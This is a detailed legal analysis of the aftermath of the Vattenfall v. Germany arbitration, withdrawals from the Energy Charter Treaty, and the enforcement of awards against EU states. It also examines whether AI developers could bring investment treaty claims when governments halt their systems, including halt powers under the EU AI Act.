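Germany's own courts had accepted its argument that the arbitration was inadmissible, but in May 2026 the ICSID tribunal found by a majority that it had jurisdiction. It then unanimously rejected the claim for 353 million euros, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors’ 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026). The tribunal found that Germany had not breached the treaty. Hengeler Mueller's *German Constitutional Court's position on inadmissibility declarations regarding ICSID arbitration* concludes that seeking such declarations from German courts is a poor use of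 a government's time and money.

The Federal Court held that a declaration prevents anyone from enforcing the award in Germany, and the Dutch cases suggest that it can also persuade a company to give up. But a declaration would not have helped Germany against Vattenfall. Germany had to ask for one before the tribunal was complete in February 2013, and it had no strong grounds until the Achmea judgment five years later.

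The Mainstream award also bears on a question the Vattenfall tribunal never answered, which is whether foreign-owned German companies can bring claims against Germany under the treaty. The majority in Mainstream accepted jurisdiction over German companies owned by the Irish group, as well as over the Irish claimants. Vattenfall's wholly owned German subsidiaries might also have met the test for jurisdiction. Krümmel was a more difficult case because E.ON owned half of it.

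### Leaving the Energy Charter Treaty

In June 2022, after about two years of negotiations, the ECT's members agreed on a modernised text that confirmed the right to regulate, ruled out claims between EU members, and let states withdraw protection from fossil fuels. The EU's version of the fossil fuel option would have kept existing investments protected for at least ten years and would not have withdrawn protection from nuclear power.

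Several EU governments thought the reform too weak and decided to leave the treaty. Germany announced its decision in November 2022 and gave climate policy as the reason. France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands had already announced plans to leave, so the Vattenfall case was at most one cause among several. The main grievance by this stage was investors' claims over coal, oil and gas.

A withdrawal takes effect one year after the member gives notice, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty*. The treaty's sunset clause, Article 47(3), then protects existing investments for another 20 years.

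| Member | Withdrawal takes effect | Existing investments protected until |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 January 2016 | January 2036 |
| France | 8 December 2023 | December 2043 |
| Germany | 20 December 2023 | December 2043 |
| Spain | 17 April 2025 | April 2045 |
| United Kingdom | 27 April 2025 | April 2045 |
| European Union, Netherlands | 28 June 2025 | June 2045 |
| Sweden | 7 October 2027 | October 2047 |

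The British oil company Rockhopper has already used the clause against Italy. It sued in 2017, after Italy had left the treaty, and won about 190 million euros in 2022 over a refused drilling permit. An ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025, but on grounds unrelated to Italy's withdrawal.

The remaining members adopted the modernised treaty in December 2024. Germany had already left, so the 1994 wording governs its sunset period. The best argument against leaving when it did is that existing investors keep the old protections until 2043. If Germany had stayed and the reform had taken effect, they would have had the new, narrower ones. But Germany could not have known in 2022 whether the reform would ever take effect, and leaving at once ended protection for investments made after December 2023.

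Sweden, whose state-owned company had brought the best-known claim, stayed in the Energy Charter Treaty much longer. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 16 member states that had not left, and Sweden gave notice of withdrawal in October.

### The agreement between EU governments

The treaty's sunset clause still applies after a country leaves, so EU governments made a further agreement to stop investors from using it within the EU. The EU and every member state except Hungary signed the agreement on 18 February 2026. It records their common understanding that the ECT's arbitration clause cannot be used for claims within the EU, during the sunset period or otherwise. In approving the agreement, the EU relied on case law that even a risk of conflict with EU law makes an international agreement incompatible with EU law.

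The agreement took effect on 25 June 2026 for its first two parties, Sweden and Germany, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). France and Bulgaria followed that summer. The Vattenfall tribunal had left it to EU states eight years earlier to fix any conflict between the ECT and EU law, and the agreement was their attempt to do so.

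The same tribunal might still not have accepted the result, because it relied on Article 16 of the ECT, which protects an investor's more favourable rights. That is presumably why the governments call their agreement an interpretation of the treaty rather than a change to it. Arbitrators should give some weight to what so many members say they meant. But Japan and Switzerland, which are also parties to the ECT, did not sign, and a group of members can't settle the meaning of a shared text for everyone. No tribunal had yet tested the agreement when the Mainstream award came out in May.

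EU governments had an easier task with bilateral treaties, because the states concerned were the only parties. In May 2020, most of them agreed to retroactively end their investment treaties with one another, as Wolters Kluwer's *End of the Road* describes.

### Who can still sue Germany

An investor's nationality and the date of its investment now decide whether it can use the ECT against Germany:

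| Investor | Investment made by 20 December 2023 | Investment made later |
|---|---|---|
| From Switzerland, Japan, Turkey or another non-EU member of the ECT | Yes, until 20 December 2043 | No |
| From the United Kingdom | Probably yes, since it was still a member when Germany left | No |
| From an EU state | No under EU law, though an ICSID tribunal might accept the claim | No |

The German courts have kept this distinction between EU and other investors. India tried to avoid paying Deutsche Telekom by arguing that treaties with countries outside the EU also threaten EU law. According to Freshfields, both the Federal Court of Justice and the Constitutional Court rejected this argument. But Völkerrechtsblog's *An Unwarranted Free Pass for Extra-EU ISDS?* (2026) argues that the German decisions conflict with EU law.

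If a Swiss utility had owned Vattenfall's share of Krümmel, it could have brought the same claim without facing any of the objections based on EU law. It could even have asked German courts to enforce any award it won. No obvious principle justifies giving this right to a Swiss owner of a German power station but not to a Swedish one. The difference comes from how the EU protects its own court system, not from a judgment about whether investment arbitration is a good idea.

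### Later claims over coal

RWE filed its claim against the Netherlands on 2 February 2021. It wanted 1.4 billion euros because Dutch law bans coal-fired power from 2030, according to SOMO's *Energy giant RWE withdraws billion-euro claim against the Netherlands*. Seven weeks later it signed the nuclear settlement with Germany.

On 16 October 2023, less than three months after the Federal Court of Justice ruled against it, RWE asked the tribunal to end the case. The Dutch government's *Letter to Dutch Parliament addressing RWE legal proceedings (ICSID), coal ban* (2023) reports that the Netherlands agreed and asked the arbitrators to make RWE pay the costs of the case. The tribunal closed the case in January 2024.

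Uniper had already dropped its claim for a different reason. It nearly collapsed during the 2022 energy crisis and withdrew after the German state took it over, as CorpWatch's *RWE Drops €1.4 Billion Case Against the Netherlands in Climate Win* recounts. The tribunal refused to make Uniper pay the Dutch government's costs, according to Mealey's *ICSID Declines Cost Award After Investors End Claim Against Netherlands* (2023). The Netherlands kept its coal law without paying either company through arbitration, but it still had legal bills.

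German courts could not have stopped the Swiss utility AET's claim in the same way. The claim concerns a coal plant at Lünen that has to close by 2031. AET filed shortly before Germany's withdrawal took effect, and so did Klesch, a British investor in a German oil refinery, as Nacimiento and colleagues note. Neither company needed to file early, since the sunset clause would have protected its existing investment, but doing so avoided any argument over that protection.

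The value of the plant has become a central issue in AET's case. Alliance Sud, a Swiss campaign organisation, says that Lünen has made a loss every year since it was built. Germany's pleading of May 2026, judging by the headings in the table of contents published by OGEL, argues that AET did no checks on German law before it invested, that Swiss law obliged it to sell its stake, and that the offers for the plant in 2018 were well below what it had expected. If Germany is right, the coal law cost AET little because its shares were already worth little.

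The case was still pending in the summer of 2026. Four German and Swiss organisations had asked the tribunal in February for permission to submit their views on German climate policy.

### Enforcing awards against EU states

Courts in the EU must now refuse to enforce an award that an investor from one EU country wins against another, so these investors have sought enforcement elsewhere, above all in Washington. Most of them are owed money by Spain, which cut its support for renewable energy after 2010.

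Foreign states are normally immune from lawsuits in the United States, except in certain cases such as suits to enforce arbitration awards. Spain argued that this exception did not apply because, under EU law, it had never validly agreed to arbitrate with EU investors. In August 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in *NextEra v. Spain*. It reasoned that the ECT contains a standing offer to arbitrate, and that whether the offer extends to EU investors is a question about the agreement's scope rather than its existence.

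The lower court then confirmed the awards. American courts must treat ICSID awards like the final judgment of a state court. The judge refused to re-examine the arbitrators' jurisdiction, because the ICSID Convention does not allow it and Spain had already argued the point before them. WilmerHale's *Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards in the Post-NextEra Era* (2026) contrasts this with *Mercuria v. Poland*, which was arbitrated under the rules of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce. A Swedish court had set that award aside because of Achmea, so the American court refused to enforce it. No national court can set aside an ICSID award.

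Spain asked the US Supreme Court to review the appeals court's decision, and the Supreme Court refused on 29 June 2026. According to AGG's *Sovereign Immunity in Flux*, the US government had recommended refusal, although it disagreed with the appeals court's reasoning. The government thought judges should first decide whether an agreement to arbitrate exists. It expected Spain to lose on that question too, because the ECT gives each member's "unconditional consent" and a state can't escape a treaty by citing its internal law, which the government took to include EU law. The refusal leaves the decision in force in Washington, but courts elsewhere in the US could still decide differently.

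Other cases have followed. In September 2026 a judge in Washington ordered Spain to pay more than 106 million euros (Law360, *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*). The claim originally came from a Japanese company, so Spain could not raise the EU objection in its usual form. The following month an investor asked the appeals court to enforce an award of 61 million euros against Bulgaria, which says the treaty stopped applying when the country joined the EU (Law360, *Investor Says $68M Bulgaria Award Can't Be Nixed*). A court in Singapore has also rejected Spain's claim to immunity from a suit over NextEra's award of 290 million euros (Hanson, 2026, *Singapore Court Upholds €290M NextEra Award Against Spain*).

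None of these rulings guarantees that an investor will be paid. The holder of an award still has to find property that belongs to the debtor state and that immunity does not protect, and American law protects a state's assets more strongly than it protects the state from being sued. AGG describes creditors who have sent subpoenas about entities linked to Spain's national football team.

Germany is now in this position itself. In April 2025, two of the investors that had won the Strabag case over offshore wind power asked the court in Washington to enforce their award. IISD's *First ICSID award against Germany* (2025) gives the sum as 240 million euros. Mealey's *Court Stays Investors' Petition To Enforce 334M Euro Award Against Germany* (2026) gives it as more than 334 million by March 2026, probably because the later figure includes interest. That month, the court paused the case until an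 ICSID committee decides whether to annul the award.

EU state aid law may prevent a government from paying an arbitration award even when it wants to. On 29 July 2026 the European Commission opened an inquiry into 42 million euros that Romania owes ten solar power investors under an ECT award. Romania had changed the support scheme they relied on. The Commission's preliminary view is that both the award and its payment are unlawful state aid (Micheletti, 2026, *EU probes Romanian payout in green energy arbitration case*).

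### What a Vattenfall award would have been worth

If the tribunal had awarded Vattenfall several billion euros in 2020, Germany would almost certainly have asked an ICSID committee to annul the award, and the Strabag case suggests that American courts would have waited for the outcome. If the award had survived, Vattenfall would have had a good chance of getting it confirmed in Washington, because it had chosen ICSID and the arbitrators had already rejected the EU objection in a long and careful decision.

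Vattenfall would then have had to find billions of euros' worth of German government property abroad that was not protected by immunity. That would have been a much bigger task than collecting the sums investors are seeking from Spain under individual awards.

Vattenfall was also in a worse position to sue than most of the investors pursuing Spain in American courts, because it had a large business in Germany. Spain has asked European courts to order investors to stop their American lawsuits, and the appeals court in Washington refused to block such orders in advance. A German court could have issued a similar order against Vattenfall and punished it through its German assets if it disobeyed. Sweden, which owns Vattenfall, was also bound by EU law, and its government would have had to decide whether to let a state company try to seize another EU member's property in defiance of the EU's highest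 court.

State aid rules might have been less of a problem for Vattenfall than for the solar investors in Romania. Their award replaces a subsidy, whereas Vattenfall wanted compensation for lost operating rights, and damages a state owes are not normally aid. But the Commission could have argued that Germany owed only what its own constitution required, because the arbitration clause was invalid under EU law. Anything above that amount would then have looked like state aid. Germany might have had to recover the excess from Vattenfall, with interest, even after an American court had made Germany pay.

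The settlement avoided all of this. Vattenfall received far less than it had claimed, but Germany paid voluntarily, under a German law that the Commission had not opposed. An award would have had to be several times larger to be worth as much to Vattenfall.

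## Which AI companies could bring a treaty claim against a government that halts their system?

If a European government shut down a foreign AI system, a Chinese developer would be more likely than an American one to have a treaty it could use. China has investment treaties in force with every EU member except Ireland. The United States has them with only nine, not including Germany, France or Italy.

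The ECT would not help either developer, because it covers only energy. A halt, for this purpose, is a government order that stops a company from operating or offering an AI system in the country, for a time or for good. To challenge one under another treaty, the company would have to meet four conditions:

1. Its home country and the country that ordered the halt have an investment treaty in force.
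2. The treaty lets investors take the host government to arbitration.
3. The company qualifies as an investor from its home country.
4. It has an investment in the host country's territory.

The fourth condition is the hardest for a company that serves its customers over the internet.

### Treaties and consent to arbitration

| Developer from | Halt ordered by | Treaty in force | Investor arbitration |
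|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Germany | No investment treaty | No |
| United States | Poland | Bilateral treaty, since 1994 | Yes |
| United States | Australia | Trade agreement with an investment chapter, since 2005 | No |
| United States | South Korea | Trade agreement with an investment chapter, since 2012 | Yes |
| China | Germany | Bilateral treaty, since 2005 | Yes |
| China | Netherlands | Bilateral treaty, since 2004 | Yes |

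The nine EU members with an American treaty are all former communist countries, according to the list in UNCTAD's *United States of America*. The United States signed these treaties between 1990 and 1998, when its companies were moving into these newly opened economies. American investors have since used the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Republic of Poland* (1990) to take Poland to arbitration. Poland has not joined the ICSID Convention, so investors bring these claims under other arbitration rules.

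An American developer whose system Germany halted could go to the German and EU courts or ask its own government for help. A 1954 friendship treaty between the two countries protects property, but only the governments can enforce it, before the International Court of Justice. The United States sued Italy there under a similar treaty on behalf of the electronics company Raytheon, after the mayor of Palermo requisitioned its Sicilian plant, and lost in 1989.

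The Australian agreement shows why the second condition matters. Its investment chapter contains many of the usual promises, but the two governments decided not to let investors enforce them through arbitration.

China's older investment treaties give investors less access to arbitration than its newer ones. Its 1982 treaty with Sweden had no investor arbitration until the two countries added it in 2004. Its treaty with Italy dates from 1985, when China usually agreed to arbitrate only the amount of compensation for an expropriation. The newer treaties with Germany and the Netherlands, both on UNCTAD's list for China, are broader. Law360's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor’s 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026) reports on a German investor that sued China after being evicted from state-owned land. The tribunal accepted jurisdiction under the German treaty but rejected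 the claim, in an award ICSID published in January 2026. A Chinese investor could use the same treaty against Germany.

### Which investors could claim

An AI company normally counts as an investor of the country where it is incorporated. If a government owns shares in the company, the state defending the claim could raise the kind of objection that Germany is raising against the Swiss utility AET.

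A developer's shareholders may also be able to claim. American investors in the online retailer Coupang have given South Korea notice of a dispute under the US-Korea trade agreement, according to *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a note by the law firm White & Case. The investors say the government treated Coupang's Korean subsidiary more harshly than Korean and Chinese competitors after a data breach.

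Claims by foreign shareholders could matter most if the United States halted an American system, because the developer would have no treaty claim against its own government, just as E.ON had none against Germany. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, for example, might have a claim because it has invested in Anthropic and the trade agreement between Singapore and the United States allows investor arbitration. A minority shareholder would still have to show how much the halt had reduced the value of its shares, which could be difficult if the company kept selling other models.

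### What counts as an AI investment

No tribunal is known to have decided whether an AI system is a protected investment, and few scholars have written about the question. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, writes that arbitration lawyers have thought much more about using AI in their work than about disputes over AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (2023) examines when treaties might cover AI. Much of the other recent writing comes from law firms, which have a commercial interest in predicting more claims.

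The fullest recent study is *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026), published by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the law firm Cooley. It explains that treaties usually define investments broadly enough to cover software and other digital assets, but that tribunals have not yet tested this. ICSID tribunals also tend to look for four features: a contribution of money or assets, some duration, risk, and a benefit to the host country's economy. Other tribunals often require only the first three.

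A data centre is the easiest asset to base a claim on. It is expensive and stays in one place for years, and Lightfoot and colleagues think it would qualify as an investment under most bilateral treaties, whether the company built or leased it. Such investments are becoming common. Eftekhar cites a UNCTAD finding that data centres accounted for more than a fifth of global greenfield investment (investment in new facilities) in 2025.

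However, a halt aimed at one AI system doesn't close the data centre. Its owner can run other software there or rent the computers to someone else. Many AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies. The data centre's owner, which has the clearest investment, might therefore lose the least from the halt.

A local subsidiary with staff and customers would also normally qualify, because most treaties, like the ECT, count shares in a company as an investment. Even a small office can be enough. In *SGS v. Philippines*, a Swiss inspection company provided most of its services outside the Philippines, but the tribunal accepted its liaison office there as a sufficient link.

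However, if the subsidiary only markets the system and passes most of the revenue to its parent, its shares could have little value. The parent would then have to argue that the lost revenue belonged to a local investment and not to a business it ran from its home country.

Model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds, are harder to classify. A developer might keep a copy on rented servers in the host country to speed up the service or comply with local data rules. Trade secret law probably protects confidential weights, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright does. *Einarsson*, a pending case against Canada over seismic survey data, could help settle whether data can be an investment.

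Even if weights count as property, a local copy is a weak investment by itself. Copying a file costs almost nothing, and after a halt the developer still has the original but loses the opportunity to sell the model's output in that country. Tribunals often consider a business operation as a whole, so the copy would strengthen a claim more as part of a local business with servers, contracts and customers. A developer that publishes its weights openly would have an even weaker case, because it has no stake in the computers other people run them on.

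A company that sells its service entirely from abroad would probably fail the fourth condition. In *Bayview v. Mexico*, Texan water users complained that Mexico was withholding river water. The tribunal held that the North American trade agreement did not protect investors whose investments were "wholly confined to their own national States". In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian drug company prepared products in Canada for the American market. The tribunal treated this as cross-border trade rather than investment, even though the company had spent money to meet American rules.

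Other decisions point the other way, including *European Media Ventures v. Czech Republic*, where the tribunal found that a contract with a Czech television company was "firmly anchored" in the country because it concerned a licence to broadcast there. Lightfoot and colleagues infer that local users and revenue might be a sufficient link, but warn that a company with no local presence might count as a trader instead of an investor.

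Their warning is more convincing than their inference that having customers in a country counts as an investment there. If it did, almost every exporter would be an investor, and the requirement of an investment in the host's territory would mean very little. Eftekhar argues more narrowly that a subscription service may qualify if the host country requires a licence or local servers. A government that makes foreign AI companies install local servers so that it can supervise them may therefore also be giving them the investment they need to bring a treaty claim.

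### Claims through another country

A company whose home country has no suitable treaty can sometimes use another country's treaty by holding its investment through a subsidiary there. Tribunals have often accepted such arrangements when the company made them before the dispute was foreseeable.

*Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* shows a limit on reorganising a company to gain treaty protection. In April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. Philip Morris, an American group, could not arbitrate under the trade agreement between the United States and Australia. In February 2011 it transferred its Australian business to its Hong Kong subsidiary, which then claimed under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The tribunal dismissed the case in December 2015 as an abuse of rights, because the company had reorganised mainly to bring a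 claim over a dispute it could already foresee.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel advises investors in AI data centres on steps to take before a dispute becomes foreseeable. A regulator's formal inquiry into a company's own model would probably make a dispute foreseeable. General concern about AI regulation probably would not, because otherwise almost no AI company could reorganise safely.

An American developer may not be able to bring a claim through its existing European subsidiary. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve European customers through Irish companies. If an Irish company sued Germany, it would face the same intra-EU objection that Germany raised against Vattenfall, so the American parent would need a subsidiary in a suitable country outside the EU. That subsidiary might also need a real business there, because some treaties, including many American ones, let a government deny protection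 to a foreign-owned company with no substantial activity in the country where it is incorporated.

Huawei held its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch cooperative, according to UNCTAD. A claim by the cooperative would have been a dispute within the EU, but the Chinese parent sued Sweden directly under China's treaty with Sweden.

### The nearest technology disputes

Huawei's case is the most advanced of the recent disputes over technology and national security. In 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator excluded Huawei's equipment from the country's 5G networks over fears that China could use it for spying. Huawei filed its claim against Sweden in January 2022. Lightfoot and colleagues report that it is seeking more than $625 million.

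The tribunal held its hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024, as ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) records. The case was still pending when Lightfoot and colleagues published their study in 2026. An award could help show how far a government may exclude a foreign technology because of what it might do later. But Huawei sold physical equipment and had a Swedish subsidiary, so the case may offer little guidance on AI services sold from abroad.

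Network operators also lost money when governments restricted Huawei. In June 2026, a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the operator TDC NET about 12 million dollars for removing Huawei equipment. The court found that the removal order had gone beyond regulation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear removal*). This was a domestic case, not a treaty claim. A company that had built its business around a halted AI system might try a similar argument. However, TDC NET owned the equipment it had to remove, while most AI customers only subscribe to a service.

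Canada's order against the Chinese camera maker Hikvision is closer to a halt. In June 2025 the government, citing national security, told Hikvision to stop all operations in the country. White & Case report that the company challenged the order in the Federal Court and threatened a claim under the Canada-China treaty.

That treaty, for example, limits consent to arbitration. An annex excludes Canada's decisions on whether to permit an investment after a national security review under the Investment Canada Act, the law Canada used against Hikvision. Hikvision would probably have to persuade a tribunal that an order to close an existing business falls outside the exclusion.

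The Dutch dispute concerns control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that the Chinese group Wingtech has owned since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the economic affairs minister used a 1952 emergency law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, this followed reports that Nexperia would move parts of its business to China. In October an Amsterdam court imposed its own emergency measures at the request of some of Nexperia's executives.

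Wingtech served notice of a treaty dispute that month, which started a six-month waiting period. Wingtech appears to meet all four conditions. Article 10(3) of the China-Netherlands treaty allows arbitration, and Wingtech is a Chinese company whose investment is its shares in a Dutch company.

China also retaliated by banning Nexperia from exporting chips made at its Chinese plants, according to The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure*. In November 2025 the Dutch government suspended its order but did not revoke it. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) reports that this followed talks between China, the United States and the Netherlands. Wingtech could not yet have started an arbitration, so the export ban probably influenced the Dutch more than the treaty did.

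IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026) reports that Wingtech said in May 2026 it intended to start an arbitration for about 8 billion dollars. By mid-November there was still no public sign that it had filed the claim, and Wingtech and Nexperia were fighting in national courts. Wingtech had sued in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia was suing Wingtech in the Netherlands for an estimated 2 billion dollars.

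On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the order had no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

### Halts of AI services so far

Italy was the first Western country to halt a major chatbot. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it on 28 April after giving users more information and more control over their data.

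OpenAI could hardly have brought a treaty claim against Italy over this, because the United States has no investment treaty with Italy that allows investor arbitration. OpenAI also had no establishment in the EU at the time, only a designated representative, so it would have struggled to show that it had an investment in Italy.

On 30 January 2025 the same authority issued a similar order against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek. China does have a treaty with Italy, but the companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The government could have cited that answer against any later claim that they were investors in Italy. A company that denies being present in a country to avoid its regulators weakens any treaty claim it might bring there.

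Other restrictions have been brief as well. In February 2025 DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean app stores on the privacy regulator's advice, and restored it in late April. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the American chatbot Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. UNCTAD lists no bilateral investment treaty between the United States and either country.

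None of these halts is known to have led to a treaty claim. Lightfoot and colleagues list 14 technology disputes since 2003, including some that never went beyond a threat, but none over a halted AI system. They think technology companies generally prefer to settle, partly because few want to sue the government of an important market. OpenAI resumed business in one country after about four weeks by changing its privacy practices, whereas an arbitration would have taken years.

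Uber's dispute with Colombia also ended early. In December 2019 the company gave notice of a claim over measures that included an order against its ride-hailing service. A Colombian court revoked the order a few months later, and Uber never registered an arbitration. An AI company seems more likely to bring a treaty claim if it has a large local business, has been permanently banned, and has lost in the national courts.

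### Halt powers in the EU AI Act

Italy relied on data protection law, but the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains its own powers to halt AI systems. Some belong to national authorities and others to the European Commission, which affects whom a company could sue.

Under Article 79, a national authority that finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaches the Act must require its operator to bring it into compliance, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The operator has at most 15 working days to do so. If the operator does not act adequately, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from the national market.

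Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must restrict the system too.

A halt that began in Germany could therefore spread to Poland. An American developer with subsidiaries in both countries could bring a treaty claim only over its Polish subsidiary, even though Germany made the original decision. Poland could reply that EU law left it no choice, but EU law does not bind the United States, whose treaty is with Poland.

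Article 82 covers a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. Such a system is the closest parallel to the German reactors, which had licences when parliament closed them. The authority must require the operator to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. The article does not expressly mention a ban, but an operator that cannot remove the risk might have to withdraw the system.

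The Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Under Article 93 it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider does not comply, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026.

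A request from the Commission would be harder to challenge under an investment treaty than a national order. The bilateral treaties bind the member states that signed them, but the EU is not a party. If a provider withdrew its model across Europe because the Commission had asked it to directly, the member states might not have taken any action against its investment. The provider could challenge the Commission in the EU courts, but even a Chinese company with subsidiaries in Germany and the Netherlands might be unable to bring a treaty claim against any government.

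## Would a claim over an AI halt succeed, and what could a government do beforehand?

A treaty claim over an AI halt would probably fail if the government had documented a danger, heard the developer and treated domestic systems the same way. It would have a better chance if officials had encouraged the developer to invest, then permanently banned its system while leaving a similar domestic one on the market. Eftekhar thinks treaty disputes over AI are very likely, but no tribunal seems to have decided one over a halt, so both predictions about the outcome are based on older cases in areas such as hazardous waste, gas tariffs and satellite spectrum. They also assume that the developer has an investment in the country and a treaty it can use.

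### How a reactor differs from an AI system

| What tribunals weigh | Closure of Krümmel and Brunsbüttel | Halt of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Permanent | Anything from hours to permanent |
| Evidence of danger | Germany's own safety panel had reported favourably on the plants | Perhaps an incident or a failed test, which the developer may know most about |
| Equal treatment | One law for the German and Swedish owners | May affect only foreign companies, if no local one has a comparable system |
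| Earlier assurances | The agreement of 2000 and the extension of 2010 | Often none, though governments make promises to attract data centres |
| Value left to the owner | Electricity volumes to sell, and a plant to dismantle | Chips, staff and a model that can earn money elsewhere |

A halt usually leaves an AI developer with more than the phase-out left the reactor owners. A data centre can run a different model the next day, whereas a reactor can only generate power. The developer also keeps the halted model and can sell it in other countries. This makes it harder for the developer to show the near-total loss that tribunals usually require for indirect expropriation.

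But an AI company loses more from a delay. Before 2011, an idle year at Krümmel only postponed the income. An AI model can be out of date within a year or two, so a six-month halt could take up a large part of its commercial life, and customers who switch to a competitor during the halt may not come back.

The evidence could favour either side. Germany had acted on a change in public attitudes, whereas a government that halts an AI system would more likely be reacting to something the system had done, which is easier to defend. But engineers understand reactors better than anyone understands how an advanced AI model will behave. Lightfoot and colleagues expect claims to fail when a state restricts AI that threatens national security or people's lives, even if the risk is untested and needs more investigation. They add that tribunals look mainly at whether the process was fair and are less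 inclined to decide for themselves how dangerous a technology is.

Equal treatment is a more difficult issue. The German law applied to the German company E.ON as well as Vattenfall, but few countries have a leading AI developer of their own, so even a general rule might affect only American and Chinese companies. Those companies would have to show that a domestic company "in like circumstances" had received better treatment. A government could answer that the domestic systems were less capable and therefore less dangerous, but it would need test results to prove it.

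Assurances matter because they can defeat the police powers defence. In *Methanex v. United States*, a case about California's ban on a petrol additive, the tribunal held in 2005 that non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose is not expropriation unless the government had specifically committed to the investor not to regulate in that way. The German utilities had negotiated an agreement with the government. But most AI companies launched their products in countries that merely had no rules against them, which is a weak basis for expecting that no such rules would be introduced.

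### A short stop, a ban on one model and a ban on a whole class

An emergency stop of a few days or weeks would almost certainly not be expropriation. Tribunals consider how intense the interference was and how long it lasted, and they disregard interference that is "merely ephemeral". Sri Lanka blocked several social media sites for a week after the terrorist attacks of April 2019, and Lightfoot and colleagues doubt that this was long enough to count as expropriation.

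A temporary measure can still break other treaty promises. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada*, an American company wanted to treat Canadian waste containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, at its plant in Ohio. Canada banned exports of this waste for about sixteen months. The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because the ban had been temporary. But it found that Canada had mainly wanted to protect its own waste industry, and it awarded the company about 6 million Canadian dollars.

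Germany's emergency stop in March 2011 shows how such an order can fail in court. RWE challenged the three-month order for its Biblis plant, and a court in Hesse ruled in 2013 that the order was unlawful, partly because the state ministry had not given RWE a hearing. In a real emergency, a government can act first and hear the company within days. Its legal position is weaker if it keeps extending a temporary order without new evidence.

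A permanent ban on one model is more likely to produce a claim, though an expropriation claim would probably fail. If the developer can keep selling its other models through the same subsidiary, it has lost only part of its business, like the pesticide company in the Chemtura case. The developer would have a stronger argument that the government had singled it out. The government should therefore be able to say which test the model failed and show that it applied the same test to others. It should also let the developer submit a corrected version, since a permanent ban for a fixable fault looks disproportionate.

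A permanent ban on a whole class of systems, such as all models above a certain level of capability, comes closest to the nuclear phase-out. It could destroy a company that sells nothing else, and it might also reduce the value of the chips, because many owners would be looking for other uses at once. The expropriation claim would be most serious here. But a general law is easier to defend as an exercise of police powers, especially if it binds domestic companies too and gives every company time to adapt. A tribunal would then have to decide whether police powers excuse a nearly total loss, a question the Vattenfall tribunal never decided.

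### The defence of necessity

A state that has broken a treaty can also plead necessity, a defence in customary international law for emergencies. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* in an Indian satellite case quotes them. The state's act must be "the only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the defence.

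Argentina relied on necessity after its economic collapse of 2001 and 2002, when it ended the peso's fixed link to the dollar and froze energy tariffs that it had promised to calculate in dollars. Foreign investors brought dozens of claims, and the tribunals disagreed about whether the crisis excused Argentina. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *State of necessity* (2011) reports that the tribunals in CMS, Enron, Sempra and several other cases rejected the defence, while those in LG&E and Continental Casualty accepted it. Albert Jan van den Berg, who later presided over the Vattenfall case, sat on both the LG&E tribunal, which excused Argentina for about seventeen months, and the Enron tribunal, which did not excuse it.

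Part of the disagreement was legal. The treaty between Argentina and the United States had a clause allowing measures "necessary" for public order or essential security, and some tribunals read the stricter conditions of customary international law into it. A review committee criticised the CMS tribunal for this but let the award stand because the arbitrators had applied the clause, though badly. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* contrasts this with the decisions in Sempra and Enron, where the committees annulled the awards. *Revisiting the Necessity Defense* (2012) concludes that the committees did not settle the question.

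An AI halt would rarely meet the customary conditions. Lightfoot and colleagues point out that a less restrictive alternative usually exists, such as limiting who may use a system. A government that had subsidised the technology might also have contributed to the danger.

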